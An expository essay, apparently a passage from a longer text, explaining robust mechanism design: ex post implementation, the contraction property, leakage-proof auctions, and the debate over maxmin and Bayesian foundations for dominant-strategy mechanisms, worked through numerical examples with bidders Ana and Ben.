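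Combining the two sets of payments may be impossible if they must add up to zero (budget balance), as when partners divide a business and have no outside money. Ana's recorded payments come from situations in which she is sure about Ben, and his come from situations in which he is sure about her. Payments add up to zero within each situation, but Ana's payment from one and Ben's from another need not. Bergemann and Morris found that the equivalence can fail under budget balance.

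This can happen only with at least three agents. Suppose Ana and Ben know each other's payoff types, and Ana reports r while Ben's report implies that her type is v. Either of them could be lying. Whatever the principal takes from Ana goes to Ben, so a heavy penalty on Ana would reward Ben for contradicting her when she is honest. Her payment in a dispute therefore can't exceed what she would pay if r were true and Ben agreed, and the ex post condition follows. With a third agent, the principal can fine both Ana and Ben and give that agent the money.

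A simpler failure can occur without payments between agents. An executor has two paintings, an original and a copy, to allocate between two heirs, Ana and Ben. Only Ben knows which painting is the original. Ana may be a collector, who values the original at 10 and the copy at 0, or she may value both at 0. If she is a collector, the executor must give each heir one painting but doesn't mind who gets which. If she isn't, Ben gets both paintings and Ana gets 4 in cash. The executor may not draw lots.

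No ex post mechanism can do this. A collector must receive the original, because she would rather claim the cash than accept a copy. But if she always receives the original, Ben can get it by lying about which one it is. Letting Ana choose a painting does work, whatever the heirs believe. She thinks she has at least an even chance of picking the original, so the choice is worth at least 5 to her, and Ben isn't asked to report anything. The environment isn't separable, because who gets which painting affects both heirs and the executor accepts either allocation. The ban on drawing lots matters because a coin toss would be worth 5 to a collector whichever painting was the original, and would satisfy the ex post condition.

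### Making every equilibrium good

So far, a mechanism has needed only one good equilibrium, but it may also have bad ones, as in Whitmeyer's example of two agents who both lie. Bergemann and Morris give a similar example in their 2003 paper. Two agents want the same thing, and each knows one of two facts that together determine which of four outcomes is right. The right outcome is worth 3 to each agent. If both lie, they get an outcome worth 1 to each, and if only one lies, they get 0, so both lying is an equilibrium.

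Asking the first agent to say also whether the second is lying, and reversing the second agent's report if so, can still fail. It gives the right outcome if the second agent always lies, because the first agent says so. But it can go wrong if there are two camps, one in which second agents are honest and one in which they lie, and first agents in each camp report what second agents in their own camp do. Each agent thinks that the other belongs to the same camp with probability 1 − ε. If ε is small, it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow their camp's convention, and the outcome is then wrong with probability ε. This happens even though all the agents agree that the other's payoff types are equally likely, and all know that they agree, because the failure comes from beliefs about behaviour that are unrelated to preferences.

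*Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) requires every equilibrium on every type space to produce the outcome the designer wants. This is equivalent to a test that removes every report that no belief about the others' types and reports would make an agent's best choice, then repeats the process with the remaining reports until no more can be removed. The mechanism passes if only honest reports survive. The test assumes that agents are rational and that this is common knowledge, but nothing else about their beliefs.

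Suppose the painting is worth v + gw to Ana and w + gv to Ben, where v is Ana's payoff type, w is Ben's, and both lie between 0 and 1. The number g measures how much each bidder's value depends on the other's type. The seller gives the painting to the bidder with the higher report, at a price of (1 + g) times the lower report. If Ben reports honestly, Ana gains v + gw − (1 + g)w = v − w by winning, so she wants to win exactly when her type is higher than his. An honest report gives her that outcome, and the same reasoning applies to Ben, so honesty is ex post incentive compatible for any g of 0 or more.

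The theorem needs honesty to be strictly best, and in this auction all winning reports are equally good. The seller can fix this by occasionally cancelling the auction and making a single bidder an offer instead. If Ana reports r and Ben reports s, the offer gives her the painting with probability r, at a price of r/2 + gs. Her expected gain is r(v + gw − r/2 − gs), which is largest when

r = v + g(w − s).

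The same report is also a best choice in the auction. If Ben understates his type by 0.1, Ana should overstate hers by 0.1g.

Ben's report can miss the truth by at most 1, so after the first round of elimination Ana's can miss by at most g. The same goes for Ben, so after the second round Ana's can miss by at most g², and after k rounds the largest possible error is gᵏ. When g is below 1, the error shrinks to zero and only honest reports survive. With g = 0.5, the error is below 0.01 after seven rounds. With g = 0.9, this takes 44 rounds, and bidders who reason through only three rounds could still misreport by up to 0.73. The result is therefore more convincing when g is small.

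When g is 1 or more, elimination stops too early. With g = 1, an Ana with type 0.2 who is sure that Ben's type is 0.8 values the painting at 1, and so does an Ana with type 0.8 who is sure that his is 0.2. No mechanism can force these two types of Ana to behave differently. If both bidders are sure that types lie between 0.1 and 0.9, there is also a dishonest equilibrium in which Ana always overstates her type by 0.1 and Ben always understates his by 0.1.

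With I agents, the weight g that each agent's value places on every other agent's type must be below 1/(I − 1). Bergemann and Morris call the general version of this condition the contraction property. They prove that, given strict ex post incentive compatibility, asking agents for their payoff types works if the property holds, and no mechanism works if it fails. With private values, g is 0, so the property always holds. If Ana's value depends on Ben's type with weight g and his depends on hers with weight h, gh must be below 1. *Robust virtual implementation* (2009) found that when g is below the same threshold, some mechanism can also tell any two types apart by their behaviour.

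Some values of g are more plausible than others. Suppose that each bidder's value is the sum of a common part with variance C and a private part with variance P, and that each bidder sees only their own total, blurred by noise with variance N. For two bidders, Bergemann and Morris's formula becomes

g = CN / (CN + 2CP + NP + P²).

This is 0.2 if the three variances are equal, and 0.74 if C and N are each nine times P. It is always below 1, so two bidders of this kind pass the test.

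Larger groups are more likely to fail the condition. Suppose three neighbours are deciding on the size of a park, and each values it at their own type plus 0.7 times the sum of the others' types. As before, a neighbour's best report is their true type plus 0.7 times the total by which they expect the others to understate. Suppose also that every neighbour either overstates or understates by 0.1, and thinks that each of the others does the opposite with probability 6/7. An overstater then expects the others to understate by 1/7 in total, and 0.7 times 1/7 is 0.1, so overstating by 0.1 is their best report. The same reasoning applies to understaters, so misreporting is an equilibrium. No common prior could produce these beliefs, because at least two of the three neighbours must be of the same kind, so the average probability that a pair differs is at most 2/3. A principal who finds such beliefs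 far-fetched has reason to consider the condition too strict.

### What everyone must still know

These results drop the assumptions about agents' beliefs but keep those about their preferences. In their 2003 example, Bergemann and Morris assume it is common knowledge among the agents and the planner which payoff types are possible, which outcomes are available and how much each outcome is worth at each profile of payoff types.

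In the auction above, the seller uses g to set the price. Suppose Ana's type is 0.6, and the seller assumes that g is 0.5 when it is really 0.6. If Ben's type is 0.65, the painting is worth 0.99 to Ana and would cost her 0.975, so she wants to win and should overstate her type. If his type is 0.70, the painting is worth 1.02 to her and would cost 1.05, so she wants to lose. Her best report again depends on what she believes about Ben, so the seller's error about preferences has removed the auction's protection against errors about beliefs.

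### Types with several dimensions

The examples so far give each agent a single number as private information. Suppose instead that Ana has inspected the painting and knows both her own taste for it, a, and its condition, c, while Ben knows only his taste, b. The painting is worth a + c to her and b + c to him, so it should go to Ana when a is greater than b. If Ana's taste is 0.6 and the condition is 0.1, she values the painting at 0.7, the same as if her taste were 0.1 and the condition 0.6. She therefore has the same reasons to choose any given report in both cases. If b is 0.3, she should get the painting only in the first case, but no ex post mechanism can reliably distinguish the two. Bikhchandani explains the general difficulty in similar terms. Ana cares about her total value, while other agents care only about her estimate of the common part, so no single number captures everything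 she knows that matters to her or to them.

*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that if private information has several dimensions and affects other agents' values, then for almost all valuation functions the only deterministic rules that can be implemented ex post choose the same alternative whatever the agents know. Any other rule requires certain rates at which one piece of information substitutes for another to be the same for all agents, and they almost never are.

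A small example shows the conflict. A council is choosing between two projects. Ana knows a and c and Ben knows b and d, all positive numbers. The first project is worth a + bc more to Ana than the second, and b + ad more to Ben. For any given report from Ben, Ana's payment can depend only on which project the council picks. Otherwise, she could choose a report that led to the same project for a lower payment. So the council must pick the first project when a + bc is above some threshold k, which depends only on b and d. By the same reasoning, it must pick the first project when b + ad is above a threshold that depends only on a and c.

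Consider a case exactly on the dividing line, where a = k − bc. With Ana's information fixed, Ben's condition requires that a small increase in d be offset by a decrease in b that is a times as large. If k changes at the rate k₁ with b and k₂ with d, this means

k₂ = −a(c − k₁) = bc² − (k + bk₁)c + k·k₁.

The left side does not depend on c, but the right side does, because b is positive. So no smooth dividing line can exist, and the council has to pick the same project every time.

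How much this result matters depends on how often real problems are exceptions to it. Bergemann and Morris (2009) list several economically natural exceptions. The ex post condition always holds when agents have common interests, and Bikhchandani showed that it can be met when agents don't care what others receive, as in many auctions. Principals may also accept a weaker standard, such as posterior implementation, which requires each agent's strategy to be optimal only given the information that the mechanism itself makes available. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which this standard can be met although ex post implementation is generically impossible.

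### Leaked bids

Something close to that weaker standard can also guide the design of a mechanism when some agents may see what others do. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* gives the example of online auctions, where a bidder may intercept rivals' bids. In the running example, suppose that Ben sees Ana's bid in a first-price auction with no reserve, and that Ana knows he will. If her value is v, a bid of z wins only if Ben's value is below z, so she expects to gain (v − z)z and still bids half her value. Ben outbids her whenever his value is higher than her bid. Average revenue falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and a quarter of the time the painting goes to the bidder who values it less.

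*Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* calls an equilibrium leakage-proof if no player acts on leaked information. Its main theorem is that a principal who wants agents' expected payoffs to be the same under every pattern of leaks needs such an equilibrium. A second-price auction has one, because an honest bid remains best after seeing the others. So does a well-designed Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. Without leaks, a Dutch auction is strategically the same as a first-price auction, but its bidders can act one at a time, so there is no simultaneous bid to spy on. The Dutch auction is not ex post incentive compatible, because a winner who learned the rival's value would often wish they had waited. Leakage-proofness is therefore weaker than the ex post condition, at least when agents do not randomise. It is equivalent to a version of posterior implementation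 for mechanisms with several stages.

A principal who wants efficiency can therefore run a second-price auction and ignore what bidders believe about leaks, but those beliefs can matter for revenue. If everybody shares a common prior about who sees whose bids, no auction of a single object earns more than Myerson's optimum. Without that assumption, the seller can sometimes earn more. Suppose both bidders are paranoid, meaning that each is sure the other will see their bid, although neither will. The paper's example is a first-price auction with a reserve of 0.5, in which the chance that a value exceeds x is 1/(x + 0.5)² for x of 0.5 or more. Myerson's optimum is 5/6, or about 0.83, while the seller earns about 0.94 on average from paranoid bidders.

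With uniform values, the same paranoia lowers the seller's revenue from 5/12 to 3/8 in a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, because a paranoid bidder with any value above the reserve does best to bid exactly 1/2. A seller who wants to exploit bidders' mistakes about leaks therefore has to know both the mistakes and the distribution of values. The paper's model varies only what bidders believe about leaks, and everyone shares one prior about values. In this model, a second-price auction with the best reserve earns 5/6 in the paper's example and 5/12 in the uniform one, whether or not the bidders are paranoid.

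## Whether a principal who wants revenue should ignore agents' beliefs

Bergemann and Morris's theorem covers a principal who knows which outcome she wants for each profile of payoff types. A seller who wants to maximize revenue can't specify outcomes this way, because the most profitable sale can also depend on what the bidders believe. In the 10/100 auction, for example, side bets let her sell profitably to a pair of low bidders, whom she turns away in the best dominant-strategy auction.

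Such a seller could also ask the bidders about their beliefs. A mechanism can include any question whose answer might be useful, so a principal who assumes less should ask more, up to agents' whole belief hierarchies. But economists who took Wilson's complaint seriously turned to mechanisms that ask only for values. Chung and Ely started from the puzzle of why doubt about beliefs should lead to simpler mechanisms.

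### Two ways to justify ignoring beliefs

Chung and Ely's seller trusts her distribution p of the bidders' values but knows nothing about their beliefs. An assumption about beliefs is a probability distribution μ over the bidders' full types, including their belief hierarchies. She considers every μ possible as long as it gives the values the distribution p.

Let R(M, μ) be the expected revenue from mechanism M under assumption μ. M can ask agents to report anything, but every type in the universal type space must do at least as well on average by participating and reporting honestly as by staying out or lying. Let D be the revenue from the best dominant-strategy auction. D is the same under every μ because bids in such an auction depend only on values.

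Chung and Ely say that dominant-strategy mechanisms have a maxmin foundation if no mechanism has a higher guarantee:

D = max over M of ( min over μ of R(M, μ) ).

They have a Bayesian foundation if there is a single assumption μ* under which no mechanism earns more:

D = max over M of R(M, μ*).

A seller who believed μ* would choose a dominant-strategy auction simply to maximise expected revenue, without any special caution. The Bayesian foundation implies the maxmin one, because

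D = max_M R(M, μ*) ≥ min_μ max_M R(M, μ) ≥ max_M min_μ R(M, μ) ≥ D.

The first inequality holds because μ* is one of the assumptions included in the minimum. The next holds because a seller who knows μ before choosing a mechanism does at least as well as one who doesn't. The last holds because the best dominant-strategy auction is one of the available mechanisms and always earns D. Both ends of the chain are D, so every term in between equals D.

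Chung and Ely prove that both foundations exist if p is regular, in a sense that extends Myerson's to correlated values. Suppose that Ana's possible values are a distance d apart. Her virtual value when she has value v and Ben has value w is

v − d · P(Ana's value is above v and Ben's is w) / p(v, w).

The distribution is regular if a bidder whose virtual value is the highest and not negative still has the highest virtual value whenever their own value rises. Affiliation (a strong form of positive correlation) and a monotone hazard rate together guarantee regularity. If the distribution is also symmetric across bidders, an English auction (open and ascending) with a suitable reserve is a best dominant-strategy auction, so the theorem gives one reason why sellers use English auctions widely.

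### Values of 4 or 9 and of 5 or 11

In Chung and Ely's example, Ana values the object at 4 or 9 and Ben values it at 5 or 11. The table shows how likely each case is and what happens in the best dominant-strategy auction.

| | Ana's value is 4 | Ana's value is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's value is 11 | 3/10: Ben buys at 11 | 1/10: Ben buys at 11 |
| Ben's value is 5 | 3/10: no sale | 3/10: Ana buys at 9 |

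Average revenue is 0.4·11 + 0.3·9 = 7.1. The seller could sell to Ana at 4 in the no-sale case, but then Ana could also get the object for 4 when her value is 9 and Ben's is 5. The seller would gain 4 in the first case and lose 5 in the second, which is equally likely. Selling to Ben at 5 fails for the same reason.

The full surplus is 8.6. The seller could extract all of it with Cremer and McLean's bets if each bidder's beliefs matched her conditional probabilities. Chung and Ely instead look for beliefs under which she can earn no more than 7.1. They give a bidder with a particular value the average of the seller's conditional probabilities given that value and given each higher value, weighted by how likely each value is.

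The seller thinks the chance that Ben's value is 11 is 1/2 if Ana's value is 4 and 1/4 if it is 9. If Ana's value is 9, she also believes 1/4, because 9 is her highest possible value. If her value is 4, she believes the weighted average of the two chances, 0.6·(1/2) + 0.4·(1/4) = 2/5. Similarly, Ben believes the chance that Ana's value is 9 is 2/5 if his own value is 5 and 1/4 if it is 11.

These beliefs seem to give the seller two opportunities. One is to bet against an Ana with value 4, who underestimates the chance that Ben's value is 11. Suppose the seller pays her 2 if Ben's value is 5 and collects 3 if it is 11. Ana thinks this bet is fair, and the seller expects to gain 0.5. But an Ana with value 9 expects to gain 0.75 from the same bet, so she will claim a value of 4 to get it unless the seller offers it to her anyway. The seller agrees with her about the odds and so expects to lose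 0.75. Ana's value is 4 in 60% of cases and 9 in 40%, so the gain and loss cancel. The seller can't profit from any other bet that an Ana with value 4 accepts, because the chance that Ben's value is 11, taken across both of Ana's values, is 2/5, which is what an Ana with value 4 believes.

The seller's other opportunity is to use bets, as Myerson did, to sell to an Ana with value 4 without giving a discount to an Ana with value 9. Suppose that an Ana who reports 4 must buy the object for 14 if Ben's value is 5, and receives 15 if it is 11. An Ana with value 4 expects (3/5)·(4 − 14) + (2/5)·15 = 0, so she is just willing to take part. An Ana with value 9 expects (3/4)·(9 − 14) + (1/4)·15 = 0 from claiming 4, so she is just willing to report her value honestly. But the seller thinks Ben's two values are equally likely, so she expects to lose 0.5 on an Ana with value 4. Every other pair of payments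 that satisfies both conditions loses at least as much. The 2004 working paper gives the minimum loss as 1, but this slip does not affect its conclusion. Averaged over all of Ana's values, the loss is 0.3, the same as the seller would lose by selling to Ana at 4 in a dominant-strategy auction.

A short calculation rules out every other scheme as well. Under these beliefs each value has only one type, so a mechanism is just a set of winning probabilities and payments for each pair of values. Let q4(w) and x4(w) be Ana's probability of winning and her payment when she reports 4 and Ben reports w, and define q9 and x9 in the same way. An Ana with value 4 must be willing to take part:

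(3/5)·(4·q4(5) − x4(5)) + (2/5)·(4·q4(11) − x4(11)) ≥ 0.

An Ana with value 9 must not gain by claiming 4:

(3/4)·(9·q9(5) − x9(5)) + (1/4)·(9·q9(11) − x9(11)) ≥ (3/4)·(9·q4(5) − x4(5)) + (1/4)·(9·q4(11) − x4(11)).

Now add two-fifths of the second inequality to the first. In the sum, x4(5), x4(11) and x9(5) each have weight 3/10 and x9(11) has weight 1/10. These are the seller's own probabilities, so the payments add up to her expected revenue from Ana, which is therefore at most

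−0.3·q4(5) + 0.7·q4(11) + 2.7·q9(5) + 0.9·q9(11).

The corresponding numbers for selling to Ben are −0.3 when the values are 4 and 5, 0.9 when they are 9 and 5, 3.3 when they are 4 and 11, and 1.1 when they are 9 and 11. The seller should therefore keep the object in the first case, sell to Ana in the second and sell to Ben in the other two. The total is then at most 2.7 + 3.3 + 1.1 = 7.1.

In a dominant-strategy auction, truth-telling must be worthwhile separately for each of Ben's values. Each of these constraints reduces the seller's revenue in proportion to the probability that Ben has that value and Ana's is v or more. Because of the averaging, the worst beliefs have the same proportions, so the seller gains nothing from having to satisfy the constraints only on average.

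Under these beliefs, a bidder with the lowest value mistakenly uses the overall frequencies of the rival's values and ignores what their own value reveals about the rival, while a bidder with the highest value makes the correct inference. In the 10/100 auction, a low bidder would think the rival was equally likely to be low or high, and a high bidder would correctly put the chance of a low rival at 1/3. By Chung and Ely's theorem, no mechanism would then earn more than 66.67, the revenue from a reserve of 100.

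### What the argument needs

The case for ignoring beliefs depends on five premises:

- The seller has the right distribution of values.
- That distribution is regular.
- The lie that tempts a bidder is the same whatever the rivals' types are. In an auction with private values, it is always to claim the next lower value.
- Bidders might hold any beliefs, including the worst ones.
- The seller ranks mechanisms by their guarantees.

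Chung and Ely give an example of what can happen without regularity. Suppose that Ana's value is 5 or 10 and Ben's is 2 or 4. The pair (5, 2) has probability 1/3, (5, 4) has 1/6, (10, 2) has 1/2, and (10, 4) has zero. The best dominant-strategy auction sells to Ana for 10 if her value is 10 and otherwise to Ben for 2, which earns 6 on average. When Ben's value is 4, Ana's is certainly 5, so the seller would rather sell to her for 5. The seller can't do this, because Ben would then claim a value of 2 and win.

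The seller can earn more than 6 whatever she believes about Ben's beliefs. If Ben's value is 4 and he thinks there is at least a 1/12 chance that Ana's value is 10, the seller can raise his price from 2 to about 2.02 and promise in return to sell him the object for about 3.82 if Ana's value is 10. He accepts, and she never has to keep the promise.

If a Ben with value 4 thinks the chance is lower than that, and a Ben with value 2 thinks it is much higher, the seller can use bets to tell them apart and then sell to Ana when Ben's value is 4. Otherwise, some Bens with value 2 also think the chance is low. The seller should offer the object to Ana at 5 if they are right, and can bet against them if they are wrong.

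No belief about the bidders' beliefs would lead this seller to choose a dominant-strategy auction, so such an auction has no Bayesian foundation here. But which mechanism does better depends on what she believes, and the example doesn't provide a single mechanism that earns more than 6 under every assumption about the bidders' beliefs. Chung and Ely left open whether a maxmin foundation could fail.

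### When the tempting lie depends on the other agents

Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, gives an example, developed with Yi-Chun Chen, in which the maxmin foundation fails. Ana and Ben each own half a unit of a good, and a broker can arrange for either to buy the other's half. A whole unit is worth 18 or 38 to Ana and 10 or 30 to Ben. The broker's profit in the best dominant-strategy mechanism is as follows.

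| Ana's value, Ben's value | Probability | Trade | Broker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 10 | 3/8 | Ana pays 9, Ben receives 5 | 4 |
| 38, 10 | 1/8 | Ana pays 9, Ben receives 15 | −6 |
| 18, 30 | 1/8 | Ben pays 15, Ana receives 9 | 6 |
| 38, 30 | 3/8 | Ana pays 19, Ben receives 15 | 4 |

The average is 3. The broker loses 6 in the second case because Ben, whose half is worth 5 to him, could claim a value of 30 and sell it for 15. But Ben gains from this lie only when Ana's value is 38. If her value is 18, he has to buy her half for 15 when it is worth 5 to him. A dominant-strategy mechanism has to compensate him for the gain he could make when her value is 38, and cannot offset that with the loss he would take when it is 18.

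The broker can do better by giving Ben a choice when his value is 10. Ben can sell his half for 5 whatever Ana's value is, or he can have the broker treat him as if his value were 30. He picks the second option if he thinks Ana's value is more likely to be 38. If he picks the first, Ana pays 9 and the broker earns 4. If he picks the second, the broker earns 6 or 4, depending on Ana's value. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for Ana. The broker therefore earns at least 4 whatever the agents' values and beliefs, a higher guarantee than any dominant-strategy mechanism provides. If Ana could only buy and Ben could only sell, dominant-strategy mechanisms would have both foundations again.

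Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, express the difference as a condition on a network. Each type is a point, each possible lie is a link between two points, and the lies that constrain the principal form the shortest paths from non-participation to each type. If these paths are the same for every rule she could implement and for every report by the other agents, a regular distribution guarantees both foundations. This covers ordinary auctions, public goods and trade between a fixed buyer and a fixed seller. It also covers auctions of several units to bidders who can understate their capacity but not exaggerate it, as when heavy penalties deter suppliers from promising more than they can deliver.

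The same issue arises when bidders' values depend on one another's information. Yamashita and Zhu (2018), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, distinguish two cases. Interdependence is only cardinal if Ben's information can change how much Ana's types value the object but not their ranking by value. The painting worth v + gw to Ana is an example, since for any w a higher v means a higher value. Interdependence is ordinal if Ben's information can reverse the ranking.

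In Yamashita and Zhu's example, Ana and Ben each have type 1 or 2, and Ana values a print at 2 if their types match and at 1 if they don't. The best ex post mechanism charges Ana 1 if Ben's type is 1, and she buys whichever type she is. If Ben's type is 2, it charges her 2, and she buys only if she is type 2. When both are type 1, Ana gains 1. The seller has to allow this because she could otherwise claim to be type 2 and pay 1. But if Ben's type is 2, the same lie would make her pay 2 for a print worth 1 to her. If she thinks Ben's types are equally likely, she expects to gain nothing by lying, so the seller is giving her more than necessary.

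When Ana's type is 1, Yamashita and Zhu's seller asks her how likely she thinks each of Ben's types is and sets her payments accordingly. If she says they are equally likely, she pays about 1.29 and gets the print when Ben's type is 1, and pays about 0.29 and gets nothing when it is 2. She pays more than before in both cases but still expects to gain about 0.21. Unless she is certain of Ben's type, she pays more in both cases and still expects to gain, so the seller earns more.

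When interdependence is only cardinal and the distribution is regular, ex post mechanisms have both foundations. If every agent also has a highest type and the set of types is rich enough, ordinal interdependence always allows improvements like this one, as long as no agent is certain of the others' types. Ordinal interdependence usually arises when a bidder knows both their own taste and something about the object's quality, because how much the information about quality matters can depend on what the others know.

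Zhang and Zhou apply the approach they used for buyers with uncertain preferences to agents' beliefs as well. One of their conditions is, roughly, that agents with the same preferences but different beliefs share at most one tempting lie that constrains the designer. For a vote between two alternatives without payments, they find that dominant-strategy rules, in particular generalised majority voting, give the best guarantee when the designer doesn't know what the voters believe about one another. They also extend Chung and Ely's result to other settings with payments, including ones where the designer knows something about beliefs. In those settings, the best mechanism makes honesty optimal under every belief the designer considers possible, the standard Lopomo and colleagues used.

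### Beliefs that do not come from a common prior

The worst beliefs in the 4/9 and 5/11 example contradict the common prior assumption, since an Ana with value 4 thinks the chance that Ben's value is 11 is 2/5 when the seller's figure is 1/2. Suppose the seller rules out such errors. Bidders may have any private information, but their beliefs must follow from the same distribution as hers. Chung and Ely show that she can then always beat 7.1:

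- If some Bens with value 5 put the chance that Ana's value is 9 below 4/9, they are right. When the seller meets one of them, she should offer Ana the object at 4, which earns 4 for certain. Offering it at 9 earns less than 9·(4/9) = 4 on average.
- If all Bens with value 5 put the chance at 4/9 or more, the seller can charge Ben 11 for the object when Ana's value is 4. When it is 9, she sells to Ana for 9 and pays Ben 7.50. Ben accepts whatever his value is, and average revenue is 0.6·11 + 0.4·1.50 = 7.2.

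In this example, the theorem therefore depends on bidders whose beliefs the seller considers wrong. It doesn't when values are independent. The seller's conditional beliefs about Ben are then the same whatever Ana's value is, so averaging them changes nothing and the worst beliefs are the common prior itself. Myerson's result already covers this case. Chung and Ely say that a common prior can also be the worst case for some distributions that are close to independent.

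They don't think the conflict weakens their theorem, because the common prior assumption is disputed and it would be inconsistent to weaken assumptions about common knowledge, as Wilson urged, while still insisting on a common prior. That is a good answer for a seller who shares Wilson's doubts, but less so for one whose bidders have studied the same sales records she has.

Pham and Yamashita (2023), in *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors*, proved that even a small departure from a common prior can remove any guaranteed gain from using bidders' beliefs. In their model, the seller and each bidder have their own priors over everyone's values. Two priors are within ε of each other if moving probability between values no more than ε apart turns one into the other. For a regular distribution and any ε above zero, the most revenue the seller can guarantee is exactly what the best dominant-strategy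 auction earns.

In the example, the seller's prior gives probability 0.3 to the pair of values 4 and 11. Suppose Ana's prior gives 0.2 to that pair and 0.1 to 4.001 and 11, and otherwise agrees with the seller's. The two priors differ only by a shift of 0.001 in Ana's value, with probability 0.1. But if Ana's value is exactly 4, she now thinks the chance that Ben's value is 11 is 0.2/0.5 = 2/5, which is the worst belief. A similar change to Ben's prior gives him the worst beliefs too. The seller's guarantee therefore drops from 8.6 under an exact common prior to 7.1 if the priors can differ even slightly.

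A seller who doesn't allow for error in her assumptions about bidders' beliefs can lose all her revenue. In Pham and Yamashita's example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2. Both values are 1 with probability 1/3, both are 2 with probability 1/3, and each mixed case has probability 1/6. The seller runs a second-price auction in which each bidder also pays 2/3 if the rival reports 2 and receives 1/3 if the rival reports 1. If she and the bidders share this prior, she extracts the full expected surplus of 5/3.

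Now suppose the bidders' priors shift some values down by ε, so that a bidder with a value of exactly 1 is sure that the rival's is 2 − ε, and a bidder with a value of exactly 2 is sure that the rival's is also 2. A bidder with value 1 expects to pay 2/3 and get nothing in return, and so stays out. Two bidders with value 2 would both lose by taking part, so there is an equilibrium in which at most one of them does, and a lone bidder pays nothing. Revenue is then zero, however small ε is, while the best dominant-strategy auction earns 1.5.

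These priors are close to the seller's, but they produce very different beliefs once bidders know their own values. In the first example, Ana would be certain that Ben's value was 11 if she had a value of 4.001, whereas with a value of 4 she thinks 5 is more likely. The error of almost 0.05 that the 10/100 seller could tolerate was an error in these later beliefs. A seller who is confident about them can therefore still profit from side bets, but one who is confident only that everyone has roughly the same prior cannot count on it. A seller who relies on sales records is more likely to be in the second position, because the records contain few observations for any exact combination of values.

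Pham and Yamashita also let the seller's own prior be wrong by up to ε. This matters even in a dominant-strategy auction, because if Ana's value is really 8.999, she will refuse a price of 9. If the seller takes ε off the winner's price, each bidder's dominant strategy is to report the listed value closest to their own. The loss of revenue then disappears as ε shrinks, so small errors in the distribution of values reduce revenue only slightly. Bachrach and colleagues' auctions for a seller who knows only one average of the distribution of values also use dominant strategies.

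### Side bets between the bidders

A guarantee depends only on a mechanism's worst case, so two mechanisms can have the same guarantee even if one usually earns more. Tilman Börgers bases an objection on this in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, a comment on Chung and Ely. According to Li, Börgers takes any dominant-strategy mechanism and constructs another that never earns less and sometimes earns more. The new mechanism lets agents who disagree bet with each other and charges them a small fee.

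Suppose a third bidder, Carl, joins Ana and Ben in a second-price auction. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that Carl's value is above 1/2, and Ben thinks the chance is 40%. Each would bet 1 against the other at even odds, expecting to gain 0.20, and would still bet if the seller charged each of them 0.10. Carl has no stake in the bet, and Ana and Ben cannot affect its result, so all three still bid their values. The seller earns 0.20 more if the bet takes place and loses nothing if it doesn't.

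Li reports that the objection fails in two situations. In the first, the bidders can bet with each other without the seller, so they have no reason to pay her a fee. In the second, the seller considers only beliefs that leave no room for speculative bets. Under a common prior, for example, Ana would learn something about Carl from Ben's willingness to bet, and she should revise her estimate until neither of them wanted the bet. But Chung and Ely's worst beliefs already violate the common prior, so a seller who takes them seriously has little reason to rule out bidders who would bet with each other.

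Li accepts that Börgers's mechanisms are better in this sense, and treats a maxmin foundation as a minimum requirement. If dominant-strategy mechanisms lack one, as in the broker's problem, some other mechanism earns more under every assumption about beliefs, so they are hard to justify. If they have one, the seller knows only that no other mechanism guarantees more. *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) later turned the objection into a criterion, which rejects a mechanism if another does at least as well in every plausible scenario and better in at least one.

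Yamashita and Zhu found a related difference between Chung and Ely's verbal and formal definitions of a maxmin foundation. Under the verbal definition, a foundation exists if every alternative mechanism does no better than the best dominant-strategy mechanism under at least one assumption about beliefs. Under the formal definition, it exists if no alternative has a higher guarantee. The definitions differ when an alternative earns more under every assumption, but by an arbitrarily small margin under some.

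Yamashita and Zhu's own scheme for selling prints is one of these. When Ana is 99% sure that Ben's type is 1, she pays about 0.00005 more than before if she is right and almost 1 more if she is wrong. The scheme does not count against ex post mechanisms under the formal definition, but a seller who is sure that nobody is ever completely certain would always earn more by using it.

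## When the agents know what the principal does not

Chung and Ely's seller is unsure what the bidders believe about one another but trusts her own estimate of how their values are distributed. A seller new to a market that the bidders have watched for years may be unsure of both. The bidders' knowledge can help her if she finds a way to use it, but they may also use it to gain at her expense.

### A distribution that only the agents know

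Suppose Ana and Ben both know how values are distributed and the seller does not. In a first-price auction, they adjust their bids without the seller's help, bidding half their values if the distribution is uniform and two-thirds if it is y². Under the revelation principle, the seller could replace this auction with one in which Ana and Ben report their values and the seller bids for them. But the seller doesn't know which fraction to use. If the seller uses half, the distribution is really y², and Ana's value is 0.6, Ana wants a bid of 0.4, so she reports 0.8 even if Ben reports honestly.

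Whitmeyer proves that the principle holds in every environment only if all the priors the principal considers possible give the agents the same beliefs about one another. With two or more agents who have private types, those beliefs determine the prior, so a principal who meets this condition already knows the prior. Even a principal who knows the prior has to count on her favourite equilibrium, and one who doesn't must also count on her favourite prior.

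One of his examples, with numbers and a story added, shows why the principal needs to be optimistic about the prior. A ministry will pay for Ben to take either a beginners' course or an advanced one. Ben knows which would suit him, but he wants the advanced course either way. His employer, Ana, wants him to take the course that suits him, as the ministry does, but she doesn't know his level. In some towns three-quarters of applicants are beginners, and in others only one-quarter are. Everyone in a town knows which kind it is, but the ministry doesn't.

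If the ministry lets Ana choose, she picks the beginners' course in towns where most applicants are beginners and the advanced course in the others, so Ben gets the right course with probability 3/4 in every town. A truthful direct mechanism does worse. Ana has no private type to report, and Ben's report can't affect his chance of being sent on the beginners' course, because he would always give whichever answer made that chance smaller. So the ministry has to send him on the beginners' course with some fixed probability q. He then gets the right course with probability 1/4 + q/2 where most applicants are beginners, and 3/4 − q/2 where most are not.

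The lower of these two numbers is never above 1/2. Their average is exactly 1/2, so a ministry that thinks the two sorts of town are equally likely also loses 1/4 by insisting on truthful reports. Only a ministry that judged by its best case would see no loss, because with q = 1 it gets 3/4 in the towns full of beginners.

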